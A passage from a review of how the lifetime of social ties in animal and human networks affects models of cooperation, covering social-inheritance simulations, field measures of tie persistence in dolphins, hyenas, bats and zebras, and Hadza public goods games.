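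These values are rough. Ilany and Akçay inferred them from the shape of one network per species, recorded over a year or less, and did not follow newborns to see whose ties they took over. For the hyenas, hyraxes and lizards, Ilany and Akçay also kept only the strongest quarter of associations. A second estimation method gave lower values of *p*n for all four species, including 0.66 for the hyraxes and 0.38 for the lizards.

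Their model assumes that ties never change once formed, which would be a poor assumption for long-lived animals that reconsider their partners. Walker, White and colleagues (2026), in *Animal Social Network Structures Across the Fast‐Slow Continuum*, combined births and deaths with regular reviews, in which each individual could replace its two least preferred ties out of five with random new ones. Preferences determined the network's structure when animals lived through many reviews, but ties inherited at birth mattered more when they lived through only a few. For example, if everyone preferred popular partners and nobody died, the network settled around three hubs. Deaths of hubs kept disrupting this structure, and it recovered faster if newborns copied all their parent's ties. The model does not include cooperation, but it suggests that a high *p*n keeps a network steady only in species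 whose adults rarely change partners.

### Why random ties matter most

Social inheritance can put cooperators next to each other even while the network keeps changing. Ilany and Akçay gave each individual an arbitrary trait, which its offspring inherited with small changes. Individuals did not prefer similar partners, but those with ties still resembled each other more than they did when the traits were shuffled at random. If the trait were cooperation, cooperators would mostly have cooperating associates.

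Akçay (2018) added cooperation to the model in *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*. In his main version, a cooperator bears a fixed cost *C* and provides a total benefit *B*, which its associates share equally. In the donation game, by contrast, both cost and benefit grow with the number of ties. A fixed cost and benefit suit help that takes time, such as grooming, because having more associates doesn't give an animal more time. Deaths are random, and individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. The parent of a replacement can be anyone in the group, not just a neighbour of the dead individual.

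Akçay first gave everyone the same, unchanging values of *p*n and *p*r. In groups of 100 over 500 generations, cooperation persisted only when *p*r was low. *p*n made little difference, except that very high values hurt cooperation, even though strong social inheritance keeps families together.

A rough calculation, which Akçay does not give, shows why it doesn't. Let *d* be the average number of ties, *m* the average number of random ties that a newborn forms, and *r* the likeness between partners, as defined earlier for random turnover. A newborn has the same strategy as its parent, so the likeness across that tie is 1. It resembles its parent's associates as much as the parent does, so the likeness across each of those ties is *r*. It resembles strangers no more than chance predicts. Strategies never change during life, so the likeness at birth lasts as long as the tie does. This gives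 two equations, one for the total likeness across a newborn's ties and one for their number:

- *dr* = 1 + *p*n*dr*
- *d* = 1 + *p*n*d* + *m*

Together they give *r* = 1/(1 + *m*), and *p*n cancels out. Inherited ties add associates without diluting family resemblance, while random ties dilute it. Cooperators do better than defectors if *rB* > *C*, so cooperation requires *B*/*C* > 1 + *m*.

With the fitted values for dolphins and a group of 62, a newborn forms about 1.5 random ties, so the benefit must be about 2.5 times the cost. The calculation fails when *p*n is so high that nearly everyone has a tie to everyone else, because no strangers remain to compare with. Akçay found that social inheritance harmed cooperation under these same conditions.

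The condition does not require ties to last for many generations. Family lines stay together here even though no place in the network lasts long, whereas cooperators in a fixed network stay together because the places never change. A fixed network therefore describes such a group incorrectly, but its prediction that cooperation can evolve may still be right.

### Cooperation that destroys its own network

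Akçay then let *p*n and *p*r evolve. Offspring inherited both values from their parents, with occasional small mutations. Groups started with half their members cooperating, *p*n near 0.5 and *p*r near 0.001, so newborns formed almost no random ties. With *B* = 2 and *C* = 0.5, cooperation quickly became common. Then *p*r rose, cooperation collapsed, and *p*r kept rising.

In a group of cooperators, a tie to almost anyone brings a share of that individual's help. A cooperator's own cost is the same however many associates it has, so individuals that form more random ties have more offspring. The group as a whole gains nothing from these ties, because each cooperator still provides a total of *B* and a new associate only takes a share from the others. But the random ties make partners less alike, until defectors do better than cooperators.

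By the rough calculation, with *B*/*C* = 4, cooperation fails once newborns form about three random ties each, which means a *p*r of about 0.03 in a group of 100. In these simulations, about one newborn per generation had a mutated *p*r, and a typical mutation changed it by 0.01, so the threshold was only a few successful mutations away.

Ties that cost something to maintain can prevent the collapse. Suppose each tie costs each partner 0.2 and *B* = 2. A tie to a cooperator with ten associates brings 2/10 = 0.2, so individuals gain nothing from adding ties once everyone has about ten. At a cost of 0.4, the limit is about five. Akçay found that higher tie costs generally made cooperation more common in the long run.

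The same reasoning explains two odd results. Increasing *B* at first made cooperation more common, but beyond some point made it rarer, because a larger benefit justifies more random ties at the same cost. Cooperation could also persist while leaving the population worse off. With *B* = 2, average fitness was lower when each tie cost 0.4 than when ties were free, although there was more cooperation. If individuals add ties until the benefit of the last one only just covers its cost, they have ten ties at 0.2 or five at 0.4. Either way the total cost is 2, which is the whole benefit of cooperation.

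Akçay found a better outcome when he held *p*n at a high value and let only *p*r evolve. If each tie reduced its holder's payoff, cooperation stayed common and average payoffs were high. Offspring copy most of their parent's ties, so a random tie also lowers the payoffs of later descendants, which strengthens selection against forming one. Selection in the model had little effect on *p*n, so this result depends on something other than cooperation keeping *p*n high, possibly young animals staying close to their mothers. Groups also did better if two cooperators together produced an extra benefit, as they might by returning each other's help, but they ended up with very few ties.

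Cooperation fares worse in the donation game. When Akçay let costs and benefits grow with the number of ties, adding a cost per tie did not save cooperation. If cooperation is worthwhile at all in that game, the benefit of a tie to a cooperator exceeds the combined cost of helping and keeping the tie. Individuals in a cooperative population therefore always gain from more ties, and random ties increase until cooperation collapses.

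A fixed network cannot reproduce this sequence of events, because the modeller sets the number of random ties and cooperation cannot alter it. Cooperators do well on the network at the start of Akçay's simulations and badly on the one at the end. Separate models of the two networks would each predict this correctly, but neither would show that the success of cooperation turns the first network into the second. A field worker who recorded the network while cooperation was common would wrongly conclude that cooperation would last. How long it lasted would depend on how quickly the tendency to form random ties could evolve, which nobody has measured in a wild population.

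Partner choice may not solve the problem either. Akçay points out that choosiness cannot evolve in the models of Pacheco and colleagues and of Santos and colleagues. When nearly everyone cooperates, being choosy brings little advantage, so he expects choosiness to erode and cooperation then to collapse, though he did not simulate this case.

In *Population Fluctuation Promotes Cooperation in Networks*, Miller and Knowles (2015) simulated a network that ten newcomers joined in each generation, preferring to form ties with those who had earned most. Whenever the network reached its maximum size, it lost its least successful members. Individuals could also imitate one another. Cooperation spread even from a population of defectors, reached higher levels than on a static random network, and did not collapse in any of several thousand runs. This result is compatible with the collapse in Akçay's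 model, which came from the evolution of the linking rule. In Miller and Knowles's model, newcomers always look for successful partners and that rule cannot evolve, which is probably why cooperation lasted.

### Few strong ties or many weak ones

In Akçay's model, individuals evolve how readily they form ties, but all ties are equally strong. In reality, time spent on one partner is not available for another. Aubier and Kokko (2022), in *Volatile social environments can favour investments in quality over quantity of social relationships*, studied this trade-off in a model based on vampire bats. They asked whether animals that often lose partners should spread their efforts over many weak ties or concentrate on a few strong ones. Spreading protects a bat against losing its only partner, and researchers who studied real vampire bats had called it social bet-hedging.

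In the model, 500 individuals forage at each time step, and normally one in ten fails. A successful individual sets aside food in 100 small packages and decides whom to offer them to. A hungry one decides in the same way where to direct 100 requests. Food changes hands only where an offer and a request match. Under the model's formula, a hungry individual who gets no help has a 36 per cent chance of starving. Receiving half of what one successful individual sets aside reduces this to less than 4 per cent. Bonds strengthen when partners help each other and weaken after refusals. Two inherited traits determine how readily an individual asks strangers for food and how readily it gives food to them.

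Aubier and Kokko made social life less stable in their simulations in four ways: increasing random deaths, increasing foraging failures, making successful individuals unavailable to help, and erasing all history between two partners. They ran each setting for 5 million time steps. All four kinds of instability favoured individuals who concentrated on a few strong ties.

The explanation is that a broad network takes a long time to build. Individuals who approach many strangers eventually have more partners and survive better in old age, but while young they form bonds slowly and have fewer working partnerships than individuals who concentrate on a few. In an unstable environment, most individuals die before they can benefit from a broad network, so selection favours what works early in life. The intuitive answer is based only on survivors who have lost a friend and leaves out the animals that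 died young.

A fixed-network model leaves out this early period, because each newborn receives a complete set of ties along with its place. That may not matter much if young animals inherit bonds. In further simulations, newborns started with strong bonds to their mother, their sisters or their mother's partners. Instability still favoured few strong ties in every case except the erasure of past interactions, which Aubier and Kokko consider the least realistic of the four.

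In Aubier and Kokko's model, the loss of partners can change how many ties individuals have and how strong those ties are. The model does not show whether cooperation can evolve, since everyone in it is willing to help and nobody can cheat. Allen and colleagues' results on unequal ties imply that cooperation can evolve much more easily with a few strong ties than with many weak ones. A population with high mortality could therefore lose ties quickly and still have a network that favours cooperation at any given moment. Aubier and Kokko caution that evolved differences in the number and strength of ties are distinct from the adjustments individuals make within their lifetimes, as when rhesus macaques broadened their social relationships after a hurricane devastated their population.

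## Field records: how long ties last in animal societies

Modelers use updates to measure how long ties must last for a fixed network to be a fair approximation, but field biologists measure ties in days and years. Their records cover animals from crickets to humpback whales. A society that looks stable by one measure may look unstable by another.

### Three measures of persistence

The simplest measure is the share of ties that carry over from one period to another. In *Social survival*, a study of humpback whales, researchers saw 4,358 pairs together at least once. They saw 908 of these pairs (21 per cent) together in two or more years, 155 (4 per cent) in five or more and 17 (0.4 per cent) in ten or more. These counts probably understate how long ties last, because observers record a pair in a given year only if they find both whales, and a missed whale looks the same as a broken tie.

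A second measure uses the strength of ties as well as their presence. Researchers record how strongly each pair associates in a table, called an association matrix, and correlate the tables from two periods. A correlation close to one means that the strongest pairs in the first period are still the strongest in the second. To judge whether a correlation could arise by chance, researchers shuffle the animals' names and recalculate it many times (a Mantel test). The two tables must contain the same animals, and Shizuka and Johnson point out that researchers often leave out those that died, left or arrived because networks with different members are hard to compare. The correlation then describes only the animals present in both periods, so it could be close to one even in a population that loses half its members every year.

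The lagged association rate is the chance that two animals seen together now will be together again after a given delay. It falls when animals die or leave, as well as when they change companions. Researchers compare it with the null rate, the rate expected if animals associated at random. If the lagged rate falls to the null rate, no preferences have lasted that long. If it levels off above the null rate, some ties have endured.

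Researchers usually fit this curve with a mixture of short and long relationships. For bottlenose dolphins around Italy's Aeolian Islands, *Complex Social Structure of an Endangered Population of Bottlenose Dolphins* reports a best fit of

chance of being together after *d* days = 0.38 + 0.30 × *e*^(−0.33*d*).

The first term represents constant companions, who make up 38 per cent of associates at any moment. The second represents casual acquaintances, who stay together for about three days (1 ÷ 0.33). The remaining 32 per cent separate almost immediately. By this formula, two associates have a 60 per cent chance of being together a day later and 39 per cent ten days later, after which the chance hardly changes.

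### What pooling adds and hides

Biologists often pool months or years of sightings into one network. Suppose one of the Aeolian dolphins has ten companions at a given moment, about four of them constant and three casual. The casual ones change every three days, so the dolphin goes through about 30 in a month, or fewer if some return. A network pooled over the month would show several times as many partners as the dolphin keeps.

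Over longer periods, animals also join and leave the population. Cantor, Wedekin and colleagues (2012), in *Disentangling social networks from spatiotemporal dynamics*, followed Guiana dolphins off the coast of Brazil for eight years, identifying them from photographs of their dorsal fins. They treated dolphins seen within 50 metres of each other on the same day as associates. The resulting network of 49 dolphins had 438 ties and split into three communities. The members' ranges overlapped widely, but one community consisted mainly of dolphins present early in the study and another mainly of dolphins present late in it.

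The chance that two associated dolphins would be together again halved in about 975 days. The chance of finding a given dolphin in the area halved in about 964 days, so most ties probably ended because dolphins disappeared from the area. Cantor and colleagues think these dolphins moved elsewhere rather than died, because survival in this population is high.

Treating the pooled network as fixed would place dolphins from 2002 and 2010 in the same population and mistake the years between them for a social barrier. Divisions between communities favour cooperation in several models, so this error would make cooperation look easier to evolve. Van Doorn and Taborsky warned of the opposite error, which can also happen. In the Guiana dolphins, pooling added few partners. Cantor and colleagues' figures imply that a dolphin had 14 to 19 associates on average within a single 32-month period, compared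 with 18 in the pooled network.

To treat a social network as fixed, researchers need a period short enough that most members stay, but long enough to observe most pairs that have a tie. Meier, Restrepo Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *Network indicators of cultural resilience to anthropogenic removals in animal societies*, used windows of one year for yellow baboons, two for Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins and three for African savanna elephants, to allow for their different lifespans. In a typical window, a female elephant had ties to about 85 of the 115 other females, because elephants gather in herds of several hundred when food is plentiful. On a fixed network where everyone had that many equal ties, no benefit would be large enough for selection to favour cooperation. The dolphins had about 12 ties each among 132 females. On the same kind of network, the benefit of cooperation would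 have to exceed about 14 times its cost for selection to favour it. The difference depends partly on how the researchers defined a tie, and weighting ties by strength would change both results.

In *Similar but Different*, Rubenstein, Sundaresan and colleagues (2015) analysed when associations occurred, rather than pooling them, for Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses, the two species whose full association networks Allen and colleagues found too dense. The two societies look broadly alike, but the analysis showed fundamental differences in how they change over time.

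### Ties that last for years

Some associations last for a large part of an animal's life. Kun and colleagues report that associations of seven to eight years are common among bottlenose dolphins and that some last 20 years. In disc-winged bats, about half of associations last between 150 and 420 days, and some last up to four years.

Studies that fit the lagged association rate also show how relationships divide between brief and lasting ones. The table compares the Aeolian dolphins with wild boar and red foxes. The wild boar figures come from *Long-Lasting, Kin-Directed Female Interactions in a Spatially Structured Wild Boar Social Network*, and the red fox figures come from *Understanding the intricacy of canid social systems*.

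| Animals | End within about a day | Last days or weeks | Last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild boar, two females | 9% | 10% (about a week) | 81% (potentially for life) |
| Wild boar, two males | 60% | 34% (several days) | 6% (permanent) |
| Wild boar, male and female | 76% | 24% (a few days) | 0.2% (long-lasting) |
| Bottlenose dolphins | 32% | 30% (about three days) | 38% (several years) |
| Red foxes | 53% | 14% (about 20 days) | 33% (about 15 months) |

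Boar society consists mostly of lasting bonds between females, and males stay only temporarily. A single average duration for all ties would not describe either sex well. A fixed network of females might be a fair approximation if sows learned a habit from each other, but not if the habit also spread through males.

Lasting ties don't always form a network that favours cooperation. Researchers saw 155 pairs of humpback whales together in five or more years, but these pairs involved only 20 whales, which can form at most 190 pairs. So more than 80 per cent of the possible ties among these whales lasted. In a closed group, that would be too many for clusters of cooperators to form.

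The networks of female baboons are closer to the sparse networks of the models. *Network connections, dyadic bonds and fitness in wild female baboons* uses observations of 49 adult females in one group in Botswana from 2001 to 2007. Each female came near every other member of the group daily but formed close bonds with only a few. Females had ranks similar to their mothers', and these ranks changed little from year to year. However, the group never contained more than 26 adult females at once, so a network pooled over the seven years would be about twice the size of the real group. According to Shizuka and Johnson, female baboons with better or more stable bonds survive longer.

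*Co-roosting relationships are consistent across years in a bat maternity group* studied female little brown bats in a Canadian nature park from 2012 to 2021. The bats' lagged association rate fell considerably over the first 60 to 70 days, about one season, then declined only slightly over the following years and stayed above the null rate throughout the study. In the first six years, it also rose briefly each spring when the bats returned. Some ties evidently resumed after months apart, much like the dormant ties in Zeng and colleagues' model.

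Plains zebras kept their bonds through a drought. Hex, Isbilen and Rubenstein (2025), in *Plains Zebras Prioritize Foraging Without Sacrificing Social Bonds During a Severe Drought*, observed 109 zebras from 21 harems in Kenya in 2021 and again in 2022, after two rainy seasons had failed. A harem is a stallion with two to five unrelated mares and their young. They measured a bond by how often two zebras were within one body length of each other. Bond strength in 2021 explained 73 per cent of the variation in bond strength in 2022, and the proportion of possible ties within harems that existed did not change significantly.

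Active social interactions, such as grooming, greeting and fighting, fell by about half over the same period, from about 1.05 to 0.53 per half hour. Someone who counted only these interactions might have concluded that the society was breaking up. Bonds within harems became more equal in strength, which Allen and colleagues' results suggest could make cooperation harder to sustain even though the same ties remained. The comparison covers only one year and small groups whose members live close together, so it does not show that bonds across a wider population would be as steady.

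Captive groups show how stable a network can be when no animal can leave. Ray, Las and Ulanovsky (2026), in *Structure, Dynamics, and Neural Codes in a Bat Social Network*, kept 14 wild-caught Egyptian fruit bats in a room built to resemble a cave. The bats lived in five successive groups of five to ten, some in more than one, and each group lasted three to ten weeks. The researchers tracked the distances between bats and compared each bat's daily position in the network with its typical position. The network settled within a few days after a group formed. Dominance, which they tested weekly by racing pairs of bats up a ladder, stayed stable for months.

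Ray and colleagues regard this stability as a likely upper limit for wild bats, because predators kill some and others move between colonies. They also measured how central each bat was in the network. A bat could stay central while replacing one close companion with another, so the result is better evidence that bats keep their positions than that particular pairs last.

### Ties that change quickly or with the seasons

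In other species, most ties last less than a year or two. *Sympatric Woodland Myotis Bats Form Tight-Knit Social Groups* reports that about half of associating pairs of Natterer's bats were still associating after a few days, and 35 to 45 per cent after 100 days. The share then fell until about 400 to 500 days, when it levelled off for pairs of females, which suggests that some stay together longer. Associations between red foxes declined about as fast as individuals disappeared from the study area. Two fox groups showed no apparent decline, though, and associates in them had a better than even chance of being together again after a year.

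Living in the same group does not guarantee lasting ties. Borgeaud, Sosa and colleagues (2016), in *Intergroup Variation of Social Relationships in Wild Vervet Monkeys*, followed three groups of 25 to 48 animals for two years, divided into eight three-month periods. In two groups, females' relationships changed faster than males', even though female vervets usually stay in the group they were born in while males move between groups throughout their lives. In the third, sex made no detectable difference, but juveniles' relationships changed faster than adults'.

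Some of this turnover may come from how ties were defined. Borgeaud and colleagues counted two monkeys as partners if their grooming or proximity passed a threshold on at least two of three measures, so a pair close to the threshold can gain and lose its tie repeatedly without much change in behaviour. But Shizuka and Johnson cite another field study that found vervets' grooming networks to be unstable over time, so measurement is unlikely to explain all of the turnover.

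Other networks change with the seasons or the food supply. Pinter-Wollman et al., in *Dynamics of animal social networks*, give two examples. Adult female Asian elephants have different networks in the dry and wet seasons, and spotted hyenas have different networks when prey is scarce and when it is abundant. If the same companions meet again every dry season, the network alternates between two states, as in Su and colleagues' model. Pooling the seasons would hide the alternation, and comparing a dry season with the next wet one would make lasting ties look broken. Comparing each dry season with the next dry season avoids both errors.

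Spotted hyenas have some of the longest records. *Topological effects of network structure on long-term social network dynamics*, by Ilany, Booms and Holekamp, analysed 20 years of continuous observations in Kenya. The most consistent influence on which ties formed and lasted was triadic closure, the tendency to bond with friends of friends. Sex, rank, rainfall and the abundance of prey also mattered, according to Michigan State University's *It's best to make friends of friends even spotted hyenas know that*. *Nestedness across biological scales* suggests, as a hypothesis, that hyenas' weak ties routinely form and dissolve as prey and competition change.

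Triadic closure, the tendency to form ties with friends of friends, should reduce the damage that turnover does to cooperation. A friend's friend is more likely to share a hyena's strategy than the random stranger in the earlier calculation, so a cluster can survive losing some of its ties.

### Shared places and chosen partners

Animals may meet year after year because they seek each other out, or because they use the same tree, den or feeding ground. Most field studies cannot easily separate these causes, because they infer ties from proximity. Pinter-Wollman et al. note that two animals can share a resting site without interacting. Ordinary shuffling tests, which compare the data with randomly rearranged versions, do not solve the problem. They usually assume that any two animals could have met, so an animal that never leaves the north of a valley will seem to avoid those in the south.

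Rock hyraxes are small mammals that live in groups and shelter among rocks. Bordes, Beukeboom and colleagues (2022), in *High-resolution tracking of hyrax social interactions highlights nighttime drivers of animal sociality*, fitted 28 hyraxes in Israel with proximity loggers for 27 days and recorded nearly 15,000 encounters. They built a network for each day and compared every pair of days on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.57 when they considered only which animals had ties with each other, and 0.39 when they also considered how strong the ties were.

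The first kind of similarity did not decline as the days grew further apart, as it would have if ties had been ending for good. Most of the differences between days therefore probably came from changes in who happened to meet. Bordes and colleagues think dens explain much of this stability. Hyraxes that share a den at night emerge together in the morning and forage close to shelter, so they also meet by day. The researchers acknowledge that their correlations cannot rule out the reverse, that daytime companions choose the same den.

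Audouin's gulls allow a better test because they nest in patches within large colonies, and each patch remains in use for only about a year and a half on average. Two gulls that still share a patch many years later have therefore usually moved to a new place together. Genovart, Gimenez and colleagues (2020), in *Decrease in social cohesion in a colonial seabird under a perturbation regime*, analysed 3,548 ringed gulls in Spain's Ebro Delta. Birds that had shared a patch between 2002 and 2006 were more likely than expected by chance to share one between 2007 and 2011. The patches offered similar habitat, so Genovart and colleagues think it unlikely that the birds simply preferred the same conditions.

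Foxes and other predators had reached the site from 1997 onwards, and the main colony eventually collapsed, falling from 70 per cent of the world's population to 3 per cent within a decade. Between 2012 and 2017, birds that had shared a patch before were no longer more likely than other pairs to nest together. The smaller number of birds in the later period probably doesn't explain the difference, because the earlier result held in more than 95 per cent of tests on randomly reduced samples. The gulls' records show that ties lasted longer than expected by chance before the collapse, but not how long a typical tie lasted. With 1.6 million pairs to compare, even a small excess over chance would be detectable.

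For a fixed-network model, the cause of a stable tie matters less than whether the tied animals help and imitate each other. Two hyraxes that always share a den remain neighbours whether or not they like each other. Such ties may even suit the approximation better than chosen ones, because an animal that depends on a den cannot easily leave a partner who fails to help. But these ties last only as long as the den does, and the animals may not help each other. The evidence of help is better for hyenas. Kun and colleagues cite observations that dominant females offer more food and more support in fights to subordinates they associate with closely.

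### Networks that keep their shape while their members change

Shizuka and Johnson describe two studies of wintering songbirds, one of golden-crowned sparrows and one of tits, nuthatches and related species. The networks had much the same communities each year, although 30 to 50 per cent of the birds changed. Surviving sparrows rejoined their companions from the previous winter, and newcomers joined the existing communities. In the mixed-species study, the layout of the habitat helped to preserve the communities by leading birds to repeat the same movements each year.

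The pairs were much shorter-lived than the communities. If 30 to 50 per cent of birds disappear each year, and companions disappear independently, both members of a pair are still there a year later in only 25 to 49 per cent of cases. The average tie would then last about 9 to 17 months, even if no bird ever abandoned a companion. A network drawn from one winter would still show the communities correctly a few winters later, but most of the birds in it would be gone.

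Whether a network recovers from losses depends on how the survivors respond. Simulations that delete animals from a recorded network assume that the others carry on as before. When researchers removed leaders from colonies of Indian queenless ants, the real networks changed less than such simulations predicted, because other ants took over the leaders' tasks. In wild yellow baboons, the natural deaths of the highest-ranking males had only small effects on the network, which disappeared after about a month. Removing socially important males from a captive group of pigtailed macaques had a much larger effect. To explain the difference, Shizuka and Johnson suggest that experiments may be too short to capture the recovery, and that in the wild an ageing or sick animal may move to the edge of the network before it dies.

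African elephants preserved some features of their society even when poachers killed many older females. The oldest surviving females took over central positions, and the ties that young females inherit from their mothers may also have helped. Firth and Sheldon's *The long reach of family ties* describes a recent analysis of 27 years of hyena records, spanning several generations, in which offspring formed bonds with their mothers' associates. This supports Ilany and Akçay's model of such inheritance more firmly than their original estimate, which came from a single year's network.

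Very heavy losses can change the pattern of ties. After a hurricane, a population of Atlantic bottlenose dolphins lost half its adults through death or departure. Newcomers joined the residents instead of forming their own group, but the population split into two communities. The animals that had connected the two halves were probably among those lost, and no newcomer took their place.

Among the wild crickets that Fisher and colleagues filmed, the pattern of interactions stayed stable across years, although neither the crickets nor the burrows where they meet last into the next generation. Models of one year's network predicted other years' networks equally well whether the years were close together or far apart. The population ranged from 79 to 239 crickets, and fights made up 12 per cent of interactions in the smallest population and about a third in the two years with the highest share.

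Crickets that emerged near each other interacted more, and those with a common partner were more likely to interact. These processes rebuilt the network every year, but no ties carried over. The only direct evidence of cooperation in the species is that males and females share burrows.

Long-tailed manakins, birds whose males cooperate in courtship displays, fall between the crickets and the dolphins in how long their ties last. Pinter-Wollman et al. reproduce manakin networks for successive two-year periods and cite a finding that a young male's connections predict his later status. A position he gains early can matter for years, even if the companions who helped him gain it have gone.

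### The missing half of the ratio

These studies measure how long ties last, but relative tie lifetime also depends on the time between an animal's strategy updates, which almost no field study measures. Observers record who was near whom and sometimes who groomed whom, but rarely whether an animal switched from helping to not helping or whom it copied. Without those records, we can't tell whether an eight-year tie is long or short relative to the time between updates.

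One can still calculate how often animals would have to update for their ties to last ten updates, which is enough to keep the error from random turnover small, or 150 updates, the fixation standard. If ties end at a constant rate, as assumed in the table, the Guiana dolphins' halving time of 975 days corresponds to an average tie duration of about 3.9 years.

| Ties | Average lifetime | Ties last 10 updates if each animal updates at least every | Ties last 150 updates if each animal updates at least every |
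|---|---|---|---|
| Red foxes, the lasting third of relationships | 15 months | 6 to 7 weeks | 3 days |
| Guiana dolphins | about 3.9 years | 4 to 5 months | 9 days |
| Bottlenose dolphins, common long ties | 7 to 8 years | 9 months | 18 days |
| Bottlenose dolphins, the longest ties | 20 years | 2 years | 7 weeks |

A dolphin that reconsidered a learned habit once or twice a year would meet the looser standard with its long-term companions, but a fox would have to reconsider every month or two. If the habit were inherited, none of these ties would last long enough, because strategies would change only as new generations replaced old ones.

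The study of plains zebras by Hex and colleagues comes closest to recording both how long ties last and how quickly behaviour changes, since it measured bonds and social behaviour in the same animals. The zebras' behaviour changed greatly within a year while their bonds lasted. But they were responding to a lack of food, and the study did not examine whether they copied one another.

Experiments on guppies have looked at cooperation more directly, but their results conflict. Kun and colleagues cite one in which the fish gave less help to partners that had recently failed to cooperate, and another that found no such response. If the first result is right, guppies quickly adjust how much they help individual partners, but this would not show how fast cooperation spreads from one fish to another, which is the rate needed for the models.

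## Field records: how long ties last in human societies

People can tell researchers who helped them, and they can play the same game for real goods in different years. Studies of human societies can therefore measure how fast cooperation itself changes, which the animal studies do not.

Many of these studies report that a network's overall statistics and a core of strong ties last, while weak ties and many particular partners turn over. If so, a fixed network could represent the strong ties fairly well even where it misrepresents the others.

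### Help among Tsimane men

The Tsimane of lowland Bolivia live by growing crops, hunting and fishing. *The dynamics of men's cooperation and social status in a small-scale society* (von Rueden, Redhead and colleagues, 2019) follows the men of one Tsimane village over eight years. In 2009, 2014 and 2017, each man named the other men who had shared food with him or helped him hunt, fish or farm in the previous six months. The analysis covers 60 to 74 men at a time, each present in at least two of the three years.

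The number of ties in each year limits how many can have lasted. The men had on average 7.80 ties each in 2009, 3.39 in 2014 and 6.02 in 2017. That makes about 468 ties in total in 2009 and 251 in 2014, so at least 46 per cent of the 2009 ties were missing in 2014, and more if any of the 2014 ties were new. Floods had ruined crops in 2014, and the researchers suggest that men had too little food to share widely or could not easily get around. Some of the missing ties may have resumed later, since answers about the past six months don't show whether a tie had ended or only paused.

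Von Rueden and colleagues fitted a model in which one man at a time gets an opportunity to add a tie, drop one or change nothing. They estimated about 35 opportunities per man in the five years to 2014 and 11.5 in the following three years. Men often change nothing, so these figures are upper limits on the number of changes.

Existing ties and kinship helped predict the changes. A man's odds of naming another man as a helper were 4.6 times as high if that man had already named him, 4.2 times as high if the two shared a partner, and 1.8 times as high if they were close kin. Effects multiply in this kind of model, so his odds of naming a close relative who had named him were about eight times his odds of naming an unrelated man who had not. Social status mattered much less, with each step on a ten-step scale raising by about 6 per cent a man's odds of being named. Von Rueden and colleagues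 caution that mutual naming need not mean that the men followed a strategy of returning help.

Results from other villages may differ. *Social Support and Network Formation in a Small-Scale Horticulturalist Population* analysed help among all the adults of another farming population and found that kinship and reciprocity mattered much less than shared partners and popularity. Popularity had the opposite effect among the Tsimane men, where those whom many others had named were less likely to gain further nominations. Shared partners were important in both studies.

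New ties also formed close by in the university e-mail network that Kossinets and Watts studied. Among students with no class in common, two who had a mutual contact were about 30 times as likely to start e-mailing each other as two who were one step further apart. Students without a mutual contact were about 140 times as likely to start e-mailing each other if they shared a class.

The earlier calculation for random turnover can show how much such nearby replacements help cooperation, once the starting likeness across a new tie is changed from zero to *r*². With four neighbours and ties that last two updates, the critical ratio is then 5.33, compared with 5.74 when new partners are strangers and 4 when ties are permanent. Linking to partners' partners therefore removes about a quarter of the increase caused by turnover. This assumes that the network stays free of closed triangles, although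 such linking would create them.

### Cooperation in camps that keep changing

The fixed-network approximation is harder to justify for the Hadza of northern Tanzania. About 1,000 people identify as Hadza, and a few hundred still live mainly by hunting and gathering, in camps of around 30. Camps move every few weeks, and anyone may join another camp at any time. According to *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men*, a Hadza changes camp about six times a year on average.

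Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues (2012), in *Social Networks and Cooperation in Hunter-Gatherers*, mapped the ties of 205 Hadza by asking whom they wanted to live with in the next camp and to whom they would give honey. The Hadza also played a public goods game in which each player received four sticks of honey and decided in private how many to put into a common box. The researchers added three sticks for every one given, and the camp's adult players shared the contents equally.

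People who gave more tended to have ties to others who gave more. For each extra stick a person gave, each friend gave 0.13 more sticks when ties were defined by a wish to live together, and 0.21 more when they were defined by gifts of honey. In the gift network, friends of friends also tended to give similar amounts. Generous people did not attract more ties than others. Because the study observed people at only one time, it could not show whether givers had chosen one another or had become alike after forming ties.

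Repeated visits helped to separate these explanations. Smith's dissertation, *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers And The Evolution Of Human Cooperation* (2019), analysed results from the same game, played in 2010, 2013, 2014 and 2016. This part had appeared as *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change* (2018). The data cover 383 people in 56 camps, and 137 of these people played in at least two years. About ten people played in each camp, so for each stick given, the giver got back roughly 0.4 sticks and the others together gained 3.6.

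On average, only 21.9 per cent of a person's campmates were still with them at the next visit, one to three years later. Yet the camps differed in generosity every time. Differences between camps accounted for 26, 33, 24 and 39 per cent of the variation in giving in the four years, more than shuffling the players among camps would usually produce. The margin was sometimes small. After Smith allowed for differences in willingness to gamble honey in 2013, the share was 28 per cent, and 95 per cent of shuffles gave less than 26. Willingness to gamble also differed between camps, so whatever makes campmates alike affects more than cooperation.

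The clusters did not come from cooperators staying together. People who had given more kept slightly fewer of their campmates, although the difference could be due to chance. In a comparison of 18,126 distinct pairs, two people who had given similar amounts were no more likely than other pairs to share a camp at the next visit.

Other evidence on how Hadza choose campmates is mixed. Smith asked Hadza to rank their campmates and found that they preferred to live with good hunters and cared only weakly about character. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* cites a finding that people prefer those they see as generous, such as successful hunters, and that this preference influences who moves where. Both findings could be true if people seek out hunters for their meat, however those hunters would play in a honey game.

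### How fast giving changes

Smith's data also provide one of the few direct field measures of strategy change. How much a person gave at one visit did not predict how much they gave at the next, as it would have if people were lasting cooperators or defectors. In 143 comparisons between consecutive visits, each extra stick given at the first predicted 0.00 extra sticks at the second, with a standard error of 0.09. Measuring each person's giving relative to the rest of the camp made no difference.

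How much people gave depended on the camp they were in at the time. For each extra stick that campmates gave on average, a person gave about half a stick more, or 0.36 after allowing for age, sex, number of campmates and other differences. Because campmates influence one another and share circumstances such as the local food supply, these figures do not show that one generous newcomer would raise everyone else's giving by that much.

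These results give a rough limit on the time between updates. The visits were about two years apart on average, and the standard error allows a carry-over of at most about 0.18. If each update erased a person's previous level of giving, updates would have to come at least once every 14 months to reduce carry-over that much. The limit is uncertain because a single choice between zero and four sticks is a noisy measure, and noise makes carry-over look smaller than it is. A second game a few days after the first would show how much of the change was noise.

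Updates may be much more frequent. If people spend about two months in each camp and adjust to it, they must do so within weeks, or the Hadza camps would not differ as they do. The camps would then meet the cluster standard, because clusters re-form about as fast as people move, but they fall far short of the fixation standard.

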